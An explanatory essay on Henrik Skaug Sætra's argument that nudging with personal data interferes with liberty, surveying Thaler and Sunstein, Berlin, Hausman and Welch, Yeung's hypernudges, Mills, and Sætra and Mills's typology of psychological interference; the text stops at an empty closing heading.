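# Henrik Skaug Sætra on nudging, big data and liberty

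## What is a nudge, and why do its defenders say it leaves people free?

"When nudge comes to shove: Liberty and nudging in the era of big data" is a 2019 article by the Norwegian political theorist Henrik Skaug Sætra. It examines nudging, the practice of steering people's choices without forbidding them anything, and how that practice changes when those doing the steering hold large amounts of personal data. Advocates of nudging say that it preserves liberty, but Sætra claims that it involves power and interference. He later developed this claim with Stuart Mills of the London School of Economics in *Psychological interference, liberty and technology* (Sætra and Mills, 2022), which adds that the label "freedom preserving" can make real interference sound less objectionable than it is.

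When he wrote the article, Sætra was an associate professor of political science at Østfold University College in Halden and had a side interest in Thomas Hobbes and the social contract tradition. He later moved to the University of Oslo. His staff page there, *Henrik Skaug Sætra*, describes work on the philosophy and ethics of technology, mostly artificial intelligence and robots.

### Nudges and the case for them

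The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularized the word "nudge" in their 2008 book of that name. They define a nudge as any feature of choice architecture that predictably changes what people do "without forbidding any options or significantly changing their economic incentives". Choice architecture is the way options are presented, including their order, their wording, and the default, which takes effect if the person does nothing. Whoever arranges the options is the choice architect.

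A company that offers its staff a pension plan can ask new employees to fill in a form if they want to join, or it can enrol them automatically and ask them to fill in a form if they want to leave. Employees have the same two options on the same terms either way, and those with a settled view would make the same choice. But many have no settled view, and people tend to stay with whatever is already in place, which psychologists call status quo bias. Automatic enrolment therefore draws in people who would never have sent in the form to join. It is a nudge, whereas a law obliging everyone to save or a large cash bonus for joining would not be.

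Small changes like these can have large effects, on experts as well as inattentive people. Quigley (2013), in *Nudging for Health*, reports that a new default setting on intensive care ventilators, which gave patients lower volumes of air, cut mortality by 25%. The doctors could have changed the setting back at any time. Quigley also describes a study in which Paul Rozin and colleagues made foods at a salad bar slightly harder to reach, or replaced the spoons with tongs, and customers took less of those foods.

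Thaler and Sunstein call the politics behind nudging libertarian paternalism. It is paternalist because it allows institutions to steer people towards their own good, and libertarian because people must remain free to choose otherwise. Its defenders argue that a nudge removes no options. Putting fruit at eye level in a canteen takes nothing off the menu, whereas banning junk food does. Customers are therefore as free as they were before the fruit was moved, if we measure freedom by what they may choose.

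Thaler and Sunstein also require that a nudge be easy and cheap to avoid, since keeping an option available means little if using it takes a ten-page form and a month's wait. The philosopher Yashar Saghai makes this condition more precise by calling an influence "substantially noncontrolling" when the person could easily refrain from the act if they did not want to do it. On this account, nudges sit between rational persuasion, which does not control people at all, and coercion, which does. The account depends heavily on what "easily" means, because an employee who never notices the pension default has a simple way to opt out but no occasion to use it. Riccardo Rebonato, a critic of libertarian paternalism, has warned of merely "nominal freedom of choice", in which people have alternatives but no acceptable ones.

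Defenders of nudging also argue that choice architecture is unavoidable. Thaler and Sunstein (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, argue that people's preferences are often ill-formed, so defaults, framing and starting points will inevitably influence what they choose. A pension plan must either enrol or exclude employees who do nothing. A canteen manager can arrange food to promote diners' health, to increase profit or at random, but must arrange it somehow. Sunstein (2015), in *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction*, gives the same reply to critics who see nudging as a threat to human agency. He argues that people always exercise agency within some choice architecture, and that nudges leave them free to choose. According to *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice* (2017), Thaler and Sunstein therefore consider opposition to nudging a "non-starter".

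This is a good answer to anyone who objects to influence as such, but it has limits. An employer has to pick some default, but doesn't have to pick it by working out which bias will move the most people. Many nudges, such as an extra prompt or a well-timed message, are also additions that nobody had to make.

The defenders' last argument is that a nudge serves the chooser's own good, but this is true of only some nudges. Quigley, drawing on Saghai, points out that libertarian paternalism is a way of justifying a subset of them. Since July 2011, for example, people applying for a British driving licence have had to answer a question about joining the organ donor register, a nudge that benefits someone else. Thaler and Sunstein's definition does not specify whose interests a nudge must serve. A web shop that preselects the most expensive delivery option is therefore nudging its customers, provided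 they can easily change it, but it cannot claim to be doing so for their own good.

Sunstein has since gone further. In *On Freedom* (2019), he holds that freedom really means navigability, roughly the ability to find one's way to where one wants to go. According to a discussion of the book in the online magazine Law & Liberty, he has long maintained that people are less free not only when physical obstacles stand in their way, but also when cognitive biases keep them from choosing the most effective means to their ends. On that view, a plain form or a clear signpost makes people freer. But if a bias can make someone less free, then presumably so can another person who exploits it. Sætra and Mills reject the definition (liberty, they write, "is not merely navigability") and note that Sunstein professes little interest in the older distinction between negative and positive liberty, which they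 think indispensable.

### Negative and positive liberty

The distinction between negative and positive liberty comes from Isaiah Berlin's essay "Two Concepts of Liberty". Negative liberty is the absence of interference by other people, so a wall that a neighbour builds across my right of way reduces it, but a rock that falls in the same spot does not. Positive liberty is self-mastery, or the real ability to direct one's own life. Berlin described it as the wish to be "a subject, not an object", someone "deciding, not being decided for". Gerald MacCallum later proposed a single formula for both, in which liberty is always an agent's freedom from something to do or become something. Writers on negative liberty concentrate on what the agent is free from, and writers on positive liberty on what the agent can do or become.

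Berlin distinguished liberty from the conditions that make it worth having. People who cannot afford a sports car are still free to buy one, since nobody is stopping them, but that freedom is of little use. He also saw a danger in positive liberty, because others may claim to know what a person's true self wants and force that person to be "free" against everything they actually prefer.

Whether the pension plan leaves the employee free depends on which concept of liberty is used. The employee is free in the negative sense because nobody has blocked their way. Positive liberty requires that the decision be the employee's own, which is doubtful for someone who never looked at the form. The claim that nudges preserve liberty is therefore most secure when liberty is understood negatively. Sætra and Mills dispute even this version of the claim, using a theory on which some influences on the mind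 count as interference.

Everyday language distinguishes coercion, persuasion and manipulation. An employer who threatens to dismiss staff who do not save is coercing them; the philosopher Allen Wood understands coercion as leaving a person no acceptable alternative. An employer who presents the figures and argues openly for saving is persuading them. Manipulation is harder to define. Joseph Raz wrote that it "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences or adopts goals". An employer who played on an anxious worker's dread of poverty to get a signature would fit that description, even though the worker signs voluntarily. Automatic enrolment involves no threat, lie or argument, so philosophers disagree about how to classify it. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* treats nudging as related to manipulation but not a form of it.

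### Control over one's own deliberation

The main objection to nudging before Sætra's article came from the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch in 2010. They grant that a nudge barely affects freedom in the narrow sense of the alternatives a person can choose, but they argue that it reduces autonomy, by which they mean people's control over their own evaluations and deliberation. Collins (2018) quotes their argument at length in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*

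They compare two things an employer might do. She might set up a voluntary retirement plan where there was none, and savings would rise mainly because her employees have a new option. Or she might study the weaknesses in their decision-making and design a plan that uses them to increase contributions. The employees keep all their options in the second case too, but their actions now reflect "the tactics of the choice architect" as well as their own view of the alternatives.

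Hausman and Welch also consider a more extreme case, in which subliminal messages work and a government flashes the words "Brush your teeth!" during prime-time television. No one would lose an option or pay a fine, but they think this might threaten liberty, broadly conceived, more than punishing drivers who do not wear seat belts. A driver who resents the law still chooses to buckle up, though from a limited set of options, while the viewer has been manipulated. Hausman and Welch conclude, in a passage that Gingerich (2015) quotes, that nudges are on the face of it as threatening to liberty as overt coercion, to the extent that they are attempts to undermine a person's control over deliberation.

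Hausman and Welch accept many nudges. They say that shaping people's choices must be permissible where it is unavoidable. They don't object to cooling-off periods, or to rules that make people choose without suggesting an answer, since these counteract haste and inertia without pushing anyone towards a particular option. They also ask whether a nudge distorts judgement more than the flaws already at work. A subliminal message does, whereas the order of dishes in a canteen would sway some diners even if nobody had planned it. Automatic enrolment does fairly well by these tests, since the old default relied on the same inertia. Hausman and Welch still see a moral difference between choices shaped on purpose and choices shaped by chance, because deliberate shaping imposes one agent's will on another.

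Quigley doubts that this difference matters so much. Mood, hunger, the smell of the bakery and the layout of the shelves all affect what a shopper buys, and all of them can bypass deliberation. If the complaint is only that people decide without full autonomy, it applies to most of daily life and not specifically to governments. Quigley thinks what matters is who the architect is and what they are trying to achieve. But the supermarket is an awkward example, because somebody planned the layout and the special offers to sell more. It could be a reason to worry about shops too, rather than a reason to stop worrying about governments.

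Hausman and Welch admit that an attempt at rational persuasion may succeed because of a soft smile or an air of authority. But they insist that offering someone facts and valid arguments has a different aim from using their inattention to get them to make a choice they would not judge best.

A later reply, Schmidt's *The Power to Nudge* (2017), addresses the worry that nudging puts people under someone else's control. Schmidt contends that this worry actually favours public nudging, provided the state nudges openly and under democratic control. The reply works only under those conditions. Voters can question a ministry about a pension default, but they have no comparable power over a company that adjusts what each user sees. Such a company can use what the legal scholar Karen Yeung calls a "hypernudge", a nudge continually tailored to its target using personal data.

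Hausman and Welch's objection concerns liberty "broadly understood", that is, autonomy. A defender of nudging can accept the objection and still maintain that nudges do not affect liberty in the narrow, negative sense.

### Sætra's other work on big data

Sætra wrote the nudging article alongside two others on big data, meaning the mass collection and analysis of personal data and its use in automated systems. *Freedom under the gaze of Big Brother* (2019) argues that surveillance affects people even when the observer is benign. In the Science Norway interview *Big Brother is watching you*, Sætra illustrates this with an experiment on a workplace honesty box for coffee and snacks. People paid much more when the poster behind the box showed a pair of eyes than when it showed a nature scene. The poster is a nudge by Thaler and Sunstein's definition. At that time, Sætra thought positive liberty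 provided the strongest argument against current uses of big data and negative liberty a sufficient one, but in 2022 he and Mills judged negative liberty the stronger defence. The other article, *The tyranny of perceived opinion* (2019), is about how algorithms that select what people see, together with people's own taste for agreeable news, can isolate them among like-minded people and erode their individuality. The book *Big Data's Threat to Liberty* (2021) gives surveillance, the curation of information and nudging a chapter each, the last titled "Big Data nudging and liberty", and then considers the three threats together. The nudges it discusses use detailed personality profiles and target irrational and subconscious mechanisms, whether to sell people things or to make them pay their taxes.

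## Why does Sætra think personal data changes a nudge?

Nudging has always relied on knowledge of human psychology. An employer who automatically enrols staff in a pension plan needs to know only that people tend to stick with defaults. In his 2019 article, Sætra considers what changes when the choice architect also knows a great deal about each person.

Sætra argues that big data gives a choice architect more power over people. It improves the architect's knowledge of people in general and of each individual, which lets the architect more reliably get them to do what the architect wants. Using that power to steer someone is interference, even if all their options remain open, so nudging with personal data cannot simply count as liberty-preserving. Sætra and Mills restated this argument in 2022, and their joint paper supplies the theory of liberty behind the word "interference". A defender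 of nudging is most likely to object to that part of the argument.

*'Hypernudge'* (Yeung, 2017) describes the process that produces this extra knowledge. An organisation searches large data sets for patterns, turns the patterns into predictions, and applies the predictions to new data. Many of the patterns are correlations that nobody would notice unaided. For example, a bookmaker might discover that customers who log in late at night after a loss bet more than usual. It could then send them an offer at that hour, even if nobody there could explain why the offer works.

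### Three changes

Sætra and Mills describe three ways in which big data and AI alter nudging, and cite the 2019 article for each.

Personality profiles let a choice architect target a person's weaknesses. Automatic enrolment exploits inertia, which most people share to some degree. The bookmaker's late-night offer exploits a weakness that only some customers have, and the company can leave the others alone or try something else on them. Gambling is one of Sætra and Mills's examples, along with votes, purchases and time spent on games and social networks.

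More data also improves general theories of what people are susceptible to. A psychologist may test an idea on a few hundred volunteers, whereas a large platform can test it on its users. Yeung recalls an experiment that became public in 2014, in which Facebook altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 people to see whether the emotions in other people's posts would affect their own. A company can apply what it learns this way to people whose data it has never held. Even someone who guards their privacy can visit a web page designed using the reactions of a million other visitors.

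Finally, a choice architect can fit both the content and the delivery of a nudge to one person. Mills's *Personalized nudging* (2022) draws a similar distinction. Choice personalisation varies the outcome people are nudged towards, so two employees might get different default savings rates. Delivery personalisation varies the method, so an employer who wants the same result from both might set a default for one and tell the other what colleagues are saving.

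Sætra and Mills illustrate this with a political party that campaigns on social media just before an election. The party knows whom a voter admires and shows the voter content in which those people appear in situations that hint at how they voted. The content doesn't have to ask the voter to do anything, because the party hopes that the voter's warm feelings towards those people will carry over to the party and affect the vote. Sætra and Mills add that a party could in theory generate unique text and images for every voter. Current language models and image generators make this easy.

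They concede that the campaign resembles traditional marketing, which has long used celebrities. But a celebrity who charms one voter may irritate the next, so a party that shows millions of people the same advertisement will miss some of them and alienate others. Making a separate advertisement for each voter avoids that risk. They do not mention that everyone can see a poster, including journalists and rival parties, who can object if the celebrity never supported the party, whereas an image made for one voter may have no other audience.

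In Mills's terms, the campaign personalises only the delivery. The party wants the same vote from everyone and uses what it knows about each person to find the best way to get it.

### Nudges that respond to refusal

The voter in this example might see just one well-aimed message. According to Mills's *Finding the ‘nudge’ in hypernudge* (2022), Sætra's 2019 article also concerns single, highly accurate predictions and does not address how a system might adjust to a person over time. Yeung's concept of the hypernudge adds this adjustment.

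Yeung separates systems that make a decision automatically, such as a lender's software that grants or refuses a loan, from systems that guide a decision the user still makes. Hypernudges belong to the second group. A search engine is a simple example of guidance. Users could look through hundreds of thousands of results, but most visit only the first page or two, so whoever ranks the results strongly influences what people read.

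Yeung compares a speed hump with Google Maps. Neither forces drivers to do anything, since they can take the hump at speed if they don't mind the jolt, and they can ignore a suggested turn. But the hump is the same for every vehicle, including an ambulance on its way to an emergency. Google Maps gives each driver directions based on their location and current traffic, and it works out a new route if they ignore a turn.

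Yeung identifies three flows of information behind this. A person's behaviour and surroundings change what they see next, as when a missed turn produces new directions. Data also goes back to the choice architect, who can store it and use it for something else. Finally, trends across the population feed into each person's choices, as when other drivers' phones reveal a traffic jam ahead. These nudges can also reach far more people, since a change to Facebook's algorithm can affect millions at once, while a speed hump affects one or two vehicles at a time.

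Mills, writing as a behavioural scientist, thinks this description leaves the relation between nudges and hypernudges unclear. Personalisation cannot distinguish them, because ordinary nudges can be personal too. He cites an experiment by Page, Castleman and Meyer, who texted American high school students about their applications for government financial aid for college. The researchers told students who had not started to begin, told those partway through to finish, and reminded those who had finished about supporting documents. This took a short computer script and an automated text service that school districts already had. Mills does not count it as a hypernudge, since the messages went out at fixed intervals and responded only to the student's progress, whereas Google Maps responds immediately and to much more than the driver's own behaviour.

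Mills therefore defines hypernudges as "systems of nudges which change over time and in response to feedback". An ordinary nudge ends when the person goes along with it or declines. A hypernudge follows with more nudges, perhaps of different kinds, until the person complies or leaves the system. Mills gives organ donation as an example of an ordinary nudge. If someone declines to become a donor when passing a driving test, no official then follows them to ask for just their kidneys. A social feed works more like a hypernudge, because a user who skips one post immediately gets another.

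The definition is clearer than Yeung's, but it also covers harmless systems such as navigation apps. Drivers choose their destination, and most would complain if the app stopped giving directions after one missed turn. A feed that a company has designed to keep people scrolling is just as persistent, but it serves a goal the user never chose. Whether a persistent system is objectionable therefore depends partly on whose goal it serves.

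### Avoidance, understanding and experimentation

Mills argues that hypernudges impose three burdens on the people they target. He calls the first the burden of avoidance. Declining any nudge takes a little effort, and people have to repeat that effort each time a system nudges them.

Repetition could make even weak nudges effective. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each nudge has a 20% chance of succeeding and that refusing one does not affect the chance of refusing the next. The chance of refusing ten in a row is then 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%, so at least one would succeed about 89% of the time.

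Real attempts are not independent, mainly because people differ. Someone who refuses the first offer may not want it, and will probably refuse the second too. Suppose half of all users accept any given nudge 40% of the time and the other half never accept. The first nudge still succeeds with 20% of users, but after ten the total is only about 50%. Annoyance could lower the figure further by driving people away. Other effects could raise it, because a system that learns from each refusal may choose its next attempt better, and people get tired of saying no. The figure for a real system could therefore be higher or lower than 89%.

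The burden of understanding is the difficulty of working out how and why one is being nudged. Mills reports that Facebook's feed selected about 300 posts a day for a typical user from a pool of about 1,500. Some researchers have proposed letting users decide what counts in that selection. In a simple version, each post would get a score:

Score = Ax + By + Cz

Here x might be the number of likes, y how recent the post is, and z its similarity to posts the user has engaged with before. The user sets the weights A, B and C, which add up to 100%. Someone who cares mostly about popularity might give likes 50% and the other two 25% each.

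Mills points out that this would explain less than it seems to. The user still doesn't know how the company measures similarity, or what a post has to be more recent than. Other people's likes also change the score in ways that neither they nor the user can follow. A real system also has far more than three variables. In 2013 the engineer in charge of Facebook's feed said it used up to 100,000, although a journalist's analysis the next year found that five variables explained 75% of the variation. Mills doubts that analysis would survive statistical scrutiny, and both figures are old. But if the company lets users adjust five variables out of a hundred, it has still decided which five. Mills thinks many people faced with all this will find it easier just to follow the nudge.

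The burden of experimentation arises because a hypernudging system has to learn what works. Mills represents such a system as an estimate of the probability of some outcome, given a large number of inputs:

p(Outcome) = f(a, b, c, … N)

The system looks for the arrangement of choices most likely to produce a given outcome, such as a click or a purchase. Its designers do not know in advance which inputs matter, so they have a reason to collect as much data as they can and to experiment on users. Mills cites a report that Google Maps has sent drivers on slower routes to gather data about poorly mapped roads, so even a navigation app does not always serve the driver's goal. He adds that TikTok periodically shows people videos they may not like to learn more about them.

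He also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warns that an algorithm that maximises clicks can do well by showing people what they already like, but also by changing their preferences so that they become more predictable. Russell is describing what such an objective rewards, and it would take separate evidence to show that a particular feed has changed its users in this way. If one has, the company could truthfully say that it gives people what they want, but this usual defence of personalisation would be circular because the company had shaped those wants.

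### The cost of leaving

If a hypernudge ends only when the person complies or leaves, it matters a great deal how easy it is to leave. Mills quotes the philosopher Marjolein Lanzing, who holds that people cannot opt out of hypernudges without giving up the service. A driver on a familiar road can easily switch off Google Maps, but leaving a social network can mean losing touch with friends or missing events that people announce nowhere else, and users cannot keep the social side without the feed.

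In *Freedom under the gaze of Big Brother*, Sætra argues more broadly that people lack alternatives to ways of life that feed big data, and that this leads to "something akin to forced participation" in surveillance. If he is right, the option to leave does much less to justify a hypernudge than it does to justify a pension default, which people can leave by unticking a box. Thaler and Sunstein require a nudge to be "easy and cheap to avoid", and a system that people can escape only by giving up part of their social life arguably is not.

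The word "akin" matters, however, because the high social cost of staying off popular platforms does not in itself make anyone unfree on Sætra and Mills's account. They count only interference that is morally attributable to other people as a loss of negative liberty. Again citing the 2019 nudging article, they find this cost hard to blame on anyone in particular, because it comes from many people's separate decisions to be in the same place. They compare it to a natural necessity, although one that regulation could change. The cost does keep people within reach of companies whose nudges may make them unfree. A company that deliberately made its service harder to leave would be a different matter, because it would be responsible for the obstacle.

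### The case for personalised nudges

Giving everyone the same nudge can also do harm, because people differ and what helps most of them may harm the rest. Sunstein calls this the problem of heterogeneity. In Yeung's example, speed humps make a street safer overall but delay an ambulance.

The same is true of pensions. In *The Future of Nudging Will Be Personal*, an essay in the magazine Behavioral Scientist, Mills imagines an employer nudging everyone to save 6% of their pay. That is too much for John and too little for Susan, so the employer would do better to nudge him towards 4% and her towards 8%. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a uniform default leaves 70 employees £300 better off and 30 others £400 worse off, because those 30 already save enough or have debts to pay first. The net gain is £9,000, so the scheme looks like a success. An employer who knew enough to leave the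 30 alone would raise the gain to £21,000 and harm nobody.

There is some evidence that such people exist. The UK Data Service's *Data driven decision making and personalised nudging* cites work by Thunström, Gilbert and Jones-Ritten as an example of how a nudge to save more can be bad policy if the savers suffer for it. In another study that Mills describes, a message meant to encourage saving failed with a minority of people, who took it as permission to spend more now. A choice architect who ignores such differences can do real damage, and personal data is one way to find them.

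This argument strongly supports adjusting the outcome to the person, as with John and Susan, but gives much less support to the election campaign, where the party adjusts everything except the outcome. Varying the delivery can be benign too, since the people who misread the savings message would have been better off with a different one. But in both savings cases the architect is trying to find out what would be good for the person, whereas the bookmaker needs to know only what will make the customer bet. Mills recognises the danger, and the UK Data Service article warns that the same tools are well suited to manipulation and exploitation.

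Sætra and Mills argue that fitting a nudge closely to the individual does not remove the objections to it, because no record describes a person completely. A profile that scores someone on five personality traits is a convenient abstraction, and designers fit the nudge to that abstraction. They also choose the model of personality and the method of analysis, and these choices stay hidden even if they disclose the nudge. This is compatible with the claim that profiles are good at exposing weaknesses. The bookmaker can profit from a rough correlation that is wrong about many customers, but setting the right savings rate for John requires knowing about his debts, his family and his plans.

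*Personalized nudging* raises a different concern, that personalisation threatens the universality of laws, regulation and social experiences. Employees who all face the same default can discuss it and complain about it together. That is harder when each has a different default and may not know what the others were offered.

In their 2022 paper, Sætra and Mills propose protecting privacy and regulating psychological interference by both companies and the state. They reason that without the data, a would-be manipulator cannot target a person's weaknesses. But general theories built from other people's data would remain even if one person shared nothing, which is a reason to prefer common rules to leaving each user to protect their own privacy. Strict rules could also block some of the personalisation that would help John and Susan. *Personalized nudging* argues that a nudge can be personalised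 without big data, which reduces this conflict between privacy and personalisation. For example, the schools that texted students about their applications needed to know only how far each student had got with the form.

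## Can influence on the mind count as interference with liberty?

A bookmaker that times its offers for when a customer is least able to resist them has power over that customer. Sætra's argument requires that using this power count as interference. This is hard to show on the usual understanding of negative liberty, because the bookmaker neither physically restrains the customer nor imposes a penalty. Sætra and Mills wrote their 2022 paper partly to answer three writers who think negative liberty cannot explain what is wrong in such cases.

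### The challenge to liberal theory

Yeung considers the features that Facebook designs to keep people logged in, which exposes them to more advertising. She writes that liberal political theory "has little to say about such techniques" if the company discloses them and users consent. Liberals respect people's choices, however foolish, and do not treat every loss of options as a wrong. If I take the last seat at a bar, the next customer has to stand or go elsewhere, but no liberal would call that interference. Rearranging what someone sees on a screen can seem no more like interference than taking the seat.

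Yeung thinks liberalism can object to some of this influence, because users have a right not to be deceived and do not waive it by clicking through a privacy notice. Suppose Facebook filled people's feeds with material that favoured its preferred candidates. Telling users in a notice that the feed serves the company's commercial success would not authorise this, but disclosing the political aim might, since those who stayed would have agreed to it. Hardly anyone reads such notices, however, and Yeung cites an estimate that reading them all would take a person 244 hours a year. She criticises liberal theory for how it handles less obviously deceptive techniques, where consent seems to settle the matter.

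She traces the problem to the liberal picture of the self, drawing on the legal scholar Julie Cohen. Cohen says liberals imagine a person who can reason and exercise rights in the same way whatever the surroundings. But real people come to understand themselves and the world partly through the technology they use, so asking whether an independent chooser consented is not enough. Cohen concludes that we need a postliberal theory.

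Tom Goodwin, who argued against nudging in 2012, criticizes negative liberty itself. According to Sætra and Mills, he holds that its adherents consider it an "abuse of words" to say that psychological pressure can infringe liberty. These adherents see a lack of awareness as a fact about the person rather than an obstacle in the person's way.

### Liberty and the will

Sætra and Mills reply that liberty means acting according to one's will, provided that the will formed without interference morally attributable to other people. They follow Hobbes in treating the will as the decision a person reaches after weighing appetites and aversions. They do not try to settle whether the will is free in some deeper sense. Even if upbringing and biology fully determine what a gambler wants, the bookmaker can still interfere with the gambler's will.

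Sætra and Mills compare psychological influence to a strong man who stands in an office doorway and refuses to let a weaker colleague leave. The colleague lacks only the strength to push him aside, but we would not say that the colleague is free to go. Berlin seems to treat a lack of willpower or intelligence like a lack of money, which makes a freedom less useful without removing it. Sætra and Mills ask why a person's weakness should excuse someone who applies psychological pressure if it does not excuse the man in the doorway.

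Uehiro Oxford's *New Book*, an announcement of the book *Protecting Minds*, contains a similar comparison. A doctor who vaccinates someone without consent trespasses on that person's body, and a game designer perhaps trespasses on a player's mind by using loot boxes (randomised prizes) to increase the player's desire to keep playing.

These comparisons make it seem arbitrary to exclude all influence on the mind, but they do not show that any particular nudge resembles the blocked doorway. The colleague wants to leave and knows who is in the way, whereas the bookmaker's customer wants to bet. Sætra and Mills therefore need to explain how different influences act on the will.

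### Four kinds of psychological interference

They classify psychological interference by whether the influencer's intentions are open and by what happens to the target's will.

| Kind | Intentions | Effect on the will | Online example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coercive threat | Open | Overrides it | A social network warns a user that posting certain images will lead to a ban |
| Lies and deceit | Concealed | Overrides it | A dating app sells subscriptions by falsely promising better access to attractive members |
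| Rational persuasion | Open | Changes it | A service shows a voter how well each party's aims match the voter's interests |
| Subversion of the will | Concealed | Changes it without the person realising | A social network uses what it knows about a person's susceptibilities to send alerts that keep them on the site |

The user who gives in to the threat still wants to post the images, and the dating app's subscriber still wants what the app promised but has paid for something else. Persuasion and subversion, by contrast, change what the person wants. The persuaded voter can identify the argument that changed their mind, while the user whom subversion keeps online may have no idea why they stay. Subversion also differs from deceit because it doesn't require a false statement.

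Sætra and Mills give a formal condition for a coercive threat. Let w be the act that the threatener wants to prevent, v the penalty, and !w not acting. The threat is coercive if the target expects the penalty to follow and

v + w < !w

For a threat to deter, the target must value doing the act and suffering the penalty less than not acting. They write "better" where they must mean "worse", since a threat that made acting the better option would deter nobody.

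Suppose that posting an image is worth 10 to the user, not posting is worth 0, and a ban for posting is worth −30. Posting is then worth 10 − 30 = −20 overall, so the user gives in to the threat and does not post. If the user has accounts elsewhere and the ban is worth only −4, posting is still worth 6 and the threat fails.

A bluff can coerce if the target believes it. Sætra and Mills contrast this with the philosopher Ian Carter's view that the threatener must actually carry out the threat. The condition extends easily to a user who is unsure whether a ban will follow. If the user gains 10 from posting, loses 30 from a ban, and puts the probability of a ban at p, posting has an expected value of 10 − 30p, so the threat works once the user thinks a ban is more than one-third likely.

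The condition covers threats that work, including some that are not coercive in the ordinary sense. If posting were worth 1 to the user and the ban meant a loss of 2, the user would give in, but little would be at stake. Sætra and Mills also cite Wood's stricter test, under which coercion leaves a person no acceptable alternative. They apply a similar test to a site that threatens to make users invisible unless they adapt to its algorithm. They would call this coercive only if users could not leave.

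Nudges rarely meet either standard. By definition a nudge leaves incentives roughly unchanged, so v is close to zero. An employee who opts out of a pension default, for example, faces no penalty. The closest case Sætra and Mills offer is a message about social norms, which may work through fear of other people's scorn. If most nudges interfere with liberty, they must do so by subverting the will.

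### Persuasion and subversion

Rational persuasion does not fit the scheme well. Sætra and Mills define liberty as the absence of interference and list persuasion as a form of interference, but then say it is hard to argue that persuasion infringes liberty. These claims cannot all be true. The simplest fix is to call persuasion, threats, deceit and subversion "influence" and only the last three "interference", with little loss to their account.

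Sætra and Mills would still need a reason not to count persuasion as interference. They suggest that persuaded people identify with their new will, but they admit that the targets of subversion often do too. The difference must therefore lie in the process. Persuasion openly offers reasons, while subversion works in a way the target does not perceive or cannot reasonably be expected to understand. Personal data makes even this distinction less clear, because a campaign may know which true argument will move a particular voter and when to make it, and some voters may be unable to resist. Sætra and Mills raise this possibility and say that such power cannot be regulated, but they don't say clearly whether it makes the voter less free.

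Sætra and Mills's definition of subversion is also narrower than their verdict on nudging, because it requires targets to make a reasonable effort to notice what is happening. Most employees who see a ticked box on a pension form can work out what it does, but a user is unlikely to learn why an alert arrived at eleven at night. Sætra and Mills also allow that reminders and information may be persuasion. This suggests that some nudges are acceptable and others are not, yet they conclude that nudging is "largely untenable" once we demand that people understand the reasons they act on.

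People without settled views pose a further difficulty. At one point Sætra and Mills say their account concerns attempts to make people act against their will, or to change a will "that is already formed". But many employees have not formed a will about pensions, so a default has none to subvert. Sætra and Mills's definition of liberty is broader, since it also covers how a will forms, and they need the broader version if defaults are to count as interference.

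### Does the account condemn ordinary advertising?

Advertisers played on feelings and biases long before they had personal data. Sætra and Mills cite Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp's definition of manipulation, which includes flattery and inducing guilt and would cover much everyday rhetoric. Sætra and Mills's own test is more lenient, because adults know that a poster of a film star holding a perfume bottle is meant to sell perfume. But shoppers may not realise that a store has put an expensive product first to make the next one look cheap.

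In *Is it getting too personal?*, Holmen (2023) uses a trick of this kind to compare generic and personalised advertising. A retailer that wants to sell more bread makers always shows a more expensive deluxe model before the regular one. In one version, it emails the advertisement to random addresses. In the other, it targets people whose data suggest they are likely to buy, and also makes the bread maker more prominent on the website for them. Holmen argues that if the trick undermines autonomy, it does so equally in both versions, because it exploits the same bias.

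Holmen does not accept that personalised advertising is inherently more opaque. The retailer could announce the use of biases in either version. Software could also rewrite an advertisement to exploit any of a hundred biases and send it to random people, who would be no better able to see what it was doing. Holmen agrees that personalised advertising would be worse if it exploited more people, but he considers it an open empirical question whether it does. He also cites a finding that advertisements work less well when people recognise that they use personal information inappropriately.

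Holmen thinks this leaves critics of personalised advertising with three unattractive options: rely on intuition, condemn generic advertising too, or give up the complaint about autonomy. Sætra and Mills write about liberty rather than autonomy, but their definition commits them to something like the second option, because subversion depends on what the target can understand and not on whether the influencer used personal data. Holmen says anyone who takes this option must explain why we usually tolerate similar influences, such as the design of a shop's interior. Sætra and Mills could answer that some of these reduce liberty, but too slightly to matter. That would fit their view that new technology makes old forms of manipulation harder to resist.

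### Who is responsible for what an algorithm does?

Sætra and Mills hold that interference need not be intentional. Negligence can be enough, but merely playing a part in causing an outcome is not. They attribute the effects of "algorithms set free to maximize certain variables" to identifiable people and companies.

A company might set its feed to maximise time on the site, and the system might learn, without any employee choosing this, that one user stays longest when shown quarrels late at night. The company was negligent if it had reason to expect such results and never checked, but it only caused them if nobody could have foreseen them. Sætra and Mills mention "due diligence" without specifying how much a company owes. This matters a lot because companies use these systems precisely to find patterns that nobody anticipated. Still, a company that chose the goal and can measure the results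 cannot claim ignorance for long.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation more strictly, as intentionally hidden influence on another person's decision-making. In practice the difference is smaller than it looks, because they mostly discuss "manipulative practices", strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. In their companion article, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, they identify the loss of autonomy as the deeper harm, so they don't have to show that manipulation reduces negative liberty.

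### Which nudges manipulate people?

Susser and colleagues consider nudges manipulative if they are hidden and exploit vulnerabilities. They think most nudges that Thaler and Sunstein recommend are transparent and help correct people's weaknesses. A nutrition label, for instance, gives shoppers information for an obvious purpose. They are less sure about Minnesota's attempt to improve tax compliance by telling residents that 90% of them already paid, because the state's purpose may have been hidden even though the information was true.

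Susser and colleagues disagree with Sætra and Mills mainly about how much people need to understand about a nudge. Sunstein has asked whether a government that puts graphic warnings on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues think it doesn't have to, because smokers can tell roughly why the warnings are there. But smokers could rightly feel manipulated if they discovered that the alcohol lobby had paid officials to introduce the warnings. Sætra and Mills want to know much more about a nudge, including which biases it targets, who decided to use it and by what criteria.

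When drivers for the ride-hailing company Uber tried to log off, its app might tell them that they were $10 away from making $330. Susser and colleagues say that this exploits people's preoccupation with goals but is not manipulative, because the pressure is neither hidden nor closely targeted. They would worry if the app secretly timed its messages to drivers' unpaid bills. Sætra and Mills could call even the original message subversion if drivers cannot be expected to see how it works on them. Susser and colleagues' standard seems more practical, because few people can explain the psychology behind any influence on them, including a good teacher's.

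### Replies to the defenders of nudging

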